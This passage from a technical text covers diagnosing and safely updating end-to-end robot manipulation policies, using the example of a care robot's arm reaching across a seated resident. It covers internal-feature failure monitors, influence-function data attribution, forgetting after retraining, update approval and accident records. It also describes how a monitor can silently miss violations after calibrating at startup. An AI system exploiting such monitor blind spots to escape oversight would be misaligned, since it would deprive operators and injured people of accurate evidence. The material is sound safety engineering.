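The reach wasn't due to chance, and the colour of her cardigan had little effect on it. Removing her from the image made almost no difference either, so the policy hardly responds to her presence when it chooses this route. The teapot seems to make the arm reach across. But removing the teapot from an image may also leave a smudge or an odd shadow, so engineers should try a different teapot in the same place and repeat the test on a real table with a dummy in the chair. They also need the real table because a replay shows only the next chunk of movement, which may cover 13 cm.

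They should also count how often the arm goes to each object instead of measuring how much the predicted motion changes. When Jiang and colleagues altered only the instruction, the predicted motions changed, generally most for a random sentence and less for the name of another object on the table. Yet the arm usually still went for the original object. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tabulates its real-robot trials in a more useful format, with a column for each object the arm might grasp and one for runs in which it stays idle or heads for nothing in particular.

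### Looking for the fault inside the network

Replays can show which parts of the scene matter, but not what the network computed. Suppose a gripper closes just short of a bowl. The policy may have misjudged the bowl's position or started closing the gripper too early, and both look the same on video. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called MIND that is meant to distinguish the two causes. It uses a sparse autoencoder to build a dictionary of the network's internal patterns, then matches them to facts such as "gripper near bowl" or "gripper about to close". A match counts only if the fact is true at least 90% of the time when the pattern is active in new runs. If the closing pattern is active but the near-bowl pattern isn't, MIND reports that the policy started closing the gripper too early.

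MIND detected failures much better than it explained them. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. Its written diagnosis gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA, and in 3 of 8 on a real arm with π0.5. Instability doesn't explain these errors, since the leading concept usually stayed among the top three when the researchers refitted the monitor on resampled data. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to their list of concepts, which doesn't cover every stage of a task. The list is about the robot and the objects it handles, so engineers would have to add concepts about people before MIND could explain a reach across the resident.

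The researchers also held single patterns at a high value in simulation to see whether the arm responded. With OpenVLA, 12 of 14 motion patterns moved the arm in the direction they were named for. With π0.5, one pattern was active before movements in one direction and predicted them well, but holding it at a high value reduced the share of such movements from 36% to 6%.

### Tracing the behaviour to demonstrations

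The replay doesn't show why a teapot would make the arm move across a person. Perhaps the operators recorded most of the teapot demonstrations with the chair empty and took the shortest route, along the front of the table. To test the effect of a single demonstration, engineers could remove it, retrain the policy and compare the two versions, but doing this for thousands of demonstrations would cost far too much.

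An influence function estimates the result without retraining. If $f$ is some measure of the policy's behaviour, the influence of a demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla_\theta f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\xi).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$ describes how the error on this demonstration changes with the network's parameters $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta f$ describes how the behaviour changes with them. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the error over the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive result means that giving the demonstration slightly more weight in training would increase $f$.

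Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use this to find the demonstrations that help or harm a robot's success rate. They run the policy a number of times and estimate how much each demonstration encouraged the actions in each run. They count the estimate as positive if the run succeeded and negative if it failed, and then take the average. Suppose one teapot demonstration has estimates of 0.2 and 0.1 for two successful runs, and 0.9 and 0.6 for two failed ones. Its score is

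$$\frac{0.2 + 0.1 - 0.9 - 0.6}{4} = -0.3,$$

so it probably does more harm than good. To investigate the reach, engineers could count every run in which the arm crosses in front of the resident as a failure, even if the robot clears the cup.

The best evidence that CUPID can find a true cause comes from a test with a bookshelf. A real robot arm had to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. Horizontal pulls appeared mostly with a white background in the training data, so the arm often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even if there was a book on top, and that book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of runs. CUPID used 25 test runs to identify the horizontal pulls with a white background as harmful, and the success rate rose to 84% after the researchers filtered the data and retrained the policy. Demo-SCORE, an earlier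 method that compares failed and successful runs, seems to have picked out the stacked book, which was present when the arm failed but wasn't the reason it chose the wrong pull.

In another test, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle, and the researchers had invisibly changed how the bin's weight was distributed. The policy always slid the bin and always failed. After retraining on data chosen with CUPID's help, it lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. But the altered weight distribution, which was in none of the demonstrations, had caused the failures. CUPID found data that fixed the problem, which is useful to a developer but doesn't tell an investigator what went wrong.

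The researchers had planted both problems in datasets of 120 to 160 demonstrations, so they could check the answer. Nobody knows the right answer in advance for a VLA trained on thousands of hours of recordings, where many demonstrations may each contribute a little to a failure.

### Cheaper scores and larger models

CUPID requires new runs on the robot. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by estimating how each group of training examples affects the policy's error on demonstrations held out of training. They group the examples because the effect of a single one is too small to measure reliably. In one simulated task, a policy trained on the best-scoring tenth of the data succeeded seven times as often as one trained on all of it. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses held-out error.

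This is a good way to choose training data, but it could easily miss the robot's reach across the resident. If the held-out demonstrations never show a person sitting in the way, a policy can match them perfectly and still reach across her. Wan and colleagues classify DataMIL's score as a claim about the training data, which is different from a claim about what the robot did.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found a case of this kind in 930 runs on a low-cost arm. One type of policy had learned from recordings that included the idle moments before the operator began to move. It had the lowest held-out error in the study, although the scores aren't fully comparable between types of policy. On the real arm it failed in 107 of 110 runs, mostly because the arm never left its starting position. The held-out demonstrations couldn't reveal this problem, since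 the operator always moved eventually. In matched comparisons, retraining without the idle moments raised success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, while the held-out error looked slightly worse.

The size of VLAs is another obstacle. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the computing time needed to calculate influence for 50 simulated tasks from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. But ATHENA covers only the demonstrations used to adapt a VLA to its tasks, not the much larger pretraining set. If the habit of reaching across people comes from pretraining, ATHENA won't find its source.

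### From a suspect to a cause

*TUCO* (2026), a method for choosing simulated demonstrations, makes clear that influence scores are local estimates. They describe the effect of a very small change in a demonstration's weight, so they may not predict the effect of a large change, such as removing a hundred demonstrations. A bad score is therefore only a reason to suspect a demonstration, and engineers have to retrain without it to test whether it contributed to the failure.

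*RL-IF* (2026), which concerns policies that learn by trial and error, explains why it is hard to check the estimated influence of a single training record. Removing one record often makes almost no difference, while retrained policies differ considerably by chance. Researchers therefore usually check influence estimates on groups of records. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a procedure in which they train models on random subsets of the data and see whether the summed scores for each subset rank the results correctly.

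Cowling's results show that chance can have a large effect. Four copies of SmolVLA, a small VLA, were trained on the same 200 demonstrations with only the random seed changed. The arm started moving in 2 of 10 runs with one copy, and in 3, 6 and all 10 with the others. If engineers retrain once without the teapot demonstrations and the reach disappears, the new seed may be the reason.

They should instead train several policies with the suspect demonstrations and several without. As a control, they should also train policies with the same number of other demonstrations removed at random. Xu and colleagues included a control like this, with 150 real-robot runs per policy. Policies succeeded in 60% of runs when trained on all the data, 68% after ATHENA removed a third of it, and 50% after a third was removed at random. The 8-point gain over the full data could easily be chance, but the 18-point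 gain over random removal is too large to be chance.

Suppose five policies trained on all the data each reach across a dummy in 70 to 85 of 100 staged scenes, and five trained without a random group of demonstrations do about the same. If five policies trained without the teapot demonstrations reach across in only 5 to 15, those demonstrations are a cause of the behaviour. This test takes 15 training runs and 1,500 staged scenes, while finding the deleted torso in the modular robot takes a few minutes.

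### How retraining can damage other behaviour

In the motor factory described earlier, Kim and colleagues improved the cable-insertion controller with five extra demonstrations, 16 seconds in all, from situations where it had failed. The soldering controller got 14 extra demonstrations, and the grasping controller got none. Each task had its own controller, so training one did not change the others. In an end-to-end policy, all behaviours share one set of parameters. Training the arm to go behind the teapot may therefore also change how it picks up a plate, and if the new data contain no plates, the training will not correct any resulting damage.

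These losses can be very large. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports simulated tests in which a policy learned new tasks with 93% success, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%. On six tasks it fell to 0%.

*RECALL* (2026) examined something closer to a repair, training a policy on new demonstrations of how to recover from difficult situations. A policy trained only on the new data succeeded 56.4% of the time on the tasks it was meant to retain and 0.4% of the time on those it was meant to improve. Adding the old data raised these rates to 95.6% and 49.2%. Developers should therefore keep the old demonstrations and include them in every update.

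They can also penalise changes from the old policy or train only a small add-on. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses both. But training only a small add-on doesn't guarantee that the old behaviour is preserved, as the earlier experiment on carrying bowls higher showed.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when VLAs learned one task after another by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts actions that the policy already tries, so the policy tends to stay closer to its earlier behaviour than it does with imitation, which raises the probability of a demonstrated action even if the policy was very unlikely to take it before. The result depended on several conditions, and removing any one of them brought the forgetting back.

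An approver can't rely on the average success rate to detect whether an update has made the robot worse at a particular task. If one of 20 tasks falls from 100% to 40%, the average drops by only three percentage points, and small gains on the other tasks could hide it. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that policies with similar success rates can fail in very different ways. For example, one version might fail by leaving a cup on the table, and another by dropping it in the resident's lap.

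### Ways to approve an update

Repeating all the original tests gives the strongest evidence, because it requires no assumptions about how the updated policy relates to the old one. For the design with a separate safeguard, this means running ten laboratory robots for another 12.5 days, which a manufacturer could just about do every month. The manufacturer could not repeat the 3 million hours of testing needed to show that the policy alone rarely spills hot tea on anyone.

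Testing against a fixed regression set takes much less work. The set might contain 500 staged scenes, including the reach across the resident and every other fault found so far. Testers run the old and new versions in each scene and compare them task by task, scoring success and distance from the dummy separately. This usually shows whether a common fault has come back, but it can't reveal a new fault in a scene that isn't in the set.

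The manufacturer can also run the new policy in the background on the fleet. The new policy receives the live camera images, but its commands only go into a log while the old policy controls the arm. In one week, this covers 210,000 real tasks without exposing anyone to the new policy. Engineers can search the log for moments when the new policy would have turned towards the resident and the old one didn't.

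But the robot never carries out the new policy's commands. If they would move the arm 1 cm closer to her with every chunk, that drift never builds up, because the old policy keeps the arm on its own path. The policy that never left its starting position would also look better than it is. It would propose no movement at the start of each task, but once the old policy had moved the arm, the images would resemble ordinary demonstrations and its proposals might look fine.

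In a staged release, the new policy controls a few robots first. Five robots together do 300 tasks a day, so a fault that occurs once in 100 tasks has a 95% chance of appearing on the first day, when only a few residents are at risk. But a fault that injures someone once in 20,000 hours has less than a 1% chance of appearing in the first week. The approver should therefore treat a staged release as a way to limit the damage from a bad update, not as proof that an update is good.

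The last option is to leave the policy alone and change only the safeguards. Engineers could add a rule that keeps the gripper out of the space in front of the resident's chest, and test the rule against a specification. This is probably the best first response to the daughter's complaint, because it works even if no one has found the cause. The policy's earlier test results mostly remain valid, but the arm may now stop at the edge of the forbidden space or approach the cup from an unfamiliar angle, so the team still has to test the policy and the rule together. A rule about the gripper's position can't correct a policy that tilts full cups.

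Retraining can also affect a runtime monitor that reads the policy's internal features. The same scene may produce different features after retraining, so the monitor needs a new threshold for each version of the policy.

### How much evidence one version can collect

If the manufacturer updates the policy every month, the 500 robots collect about

$$500 \times 4 \times 30 = 60{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

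with each version. If nobody comes to harm, the rule of three bounds the rate of harmful events at one per 20,000 hours. That would still allow one every ten days across the fleet, and it is 50 times the limit of one per million hours. By the time the manufacturer knows this much about a version, it has already replaced it.

Fifty clean months would add up to the required 3 million hours, but only if the approver can count all 50 versions as one policy. Evidence about parts that haven't changed is the easiest to carry over to a new policy. The arm's mass, its padding, the force cap and the brakes don't depend on which policy is installed. Tests of the person detector also carry over if the new policy brings the arm near people in the same situations as before.

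Evidence about the policy itself is much harder to carry over. Suppose engineers run both versions on recorded tasks and the commands agree to within 1 cm in 99.9% of chunks. A robot computes about 110,000 chunks in its four working hours a day, so the versions would differ by more than 1 cm in about 110 of them. Those chunks may well include the situations that the update was meant to change, and the old record is no evidence of how the new policy handles them. An approver could give the earlier hours partial credit, such as counting every ten as one, but no calculation provides the right ratio.

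The manufacturer can preserve more of the evidence by keeping the old network and adding a new one only for certain tasks. Suppose a person detector passes control to the new network when someone sits between the robot and the cup, which happens in 1 task in 50. In all other tasks, the robot runs the same policy that produced the earlier record. To show that the new network adds no more than one injury per million robot-hours, the team needs 60,000 hours of testing in scenes with someone in the way, instead of 3 million hours across all tasks. This reduction depends on the detector choosing the right network, so the manufacturer has to add a module boundary to get it.

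### What an investigator needs after an injury

If the arm had struck the resident, someone independent of the manufacturer would have to establish what happened. The preprint *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* proposes an "Independent Conformance Monitor" to produce the evidence. It sets eleven requirements for the monitor, each with a procedure for outsiders to check compliance. It also notes that missing evidence about how a machine behaved has consequences under EU law, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records.

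The monitor would respond too slowly to prevent an accident, so its role is to record measurements, which can only be as accurate as the sensors' calibration. If a sensor places the gripper 2 cm too far from the resident, averaging a thousand readings reduces random noise but leaves the 2 cm error.

The preprint also warns about checks that learn what is normal while the robot is starting up. Suppose the monitor measures normal motor current in the first minute, when cold joints need more power than usual. It then sets its alarm level too high, so the arm can later push too hard without triggering the alarm. The log shows a day without violations even though the check wasn't working. The preprint doesn't test the proposed monitor, but an approver can already look for this fault by making the robot break a limit on purpose and checking that the log records the violation.

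For an end-to-end robot, the methods in this section suggest what else an investigator should have.

| Record | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Images, instruction and joint readings | What information the policy had |
| Action chunks, their random numbers and the time each took effect | Whether a replay reproduces the motion |
| Commands before and after the safety filter, with measured motion and force | Whether the policy, the filter or the motors went wrong |
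| Exact versions of the policy and safeguards, with update dates | Whether the fault appeared after an update |
| Whether the policy or a remote operator had control | Whose action caused the injury |
| The training data for that version | Whether certain demonstrations taught the behaviour |

The manufacturer also has to keep a working copy of every policy it has released. If it has overwritten the version the robot was running during the accident, nobody can replay the accident, even if the rest of the record is complete. Staff should take the robot out of service until someone has copied its data, because an automatic update could erase the evidence.

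Many residents won't want a robot to keep hours of video from their homes. One compromise is to keep only the last ten minutes unless something triggers a save. A force sensor can trigger a save after a collision, but the reach across the resident involved no contact, so the robot also needs a button that lets the resident, her daughter or a carer save the recording.
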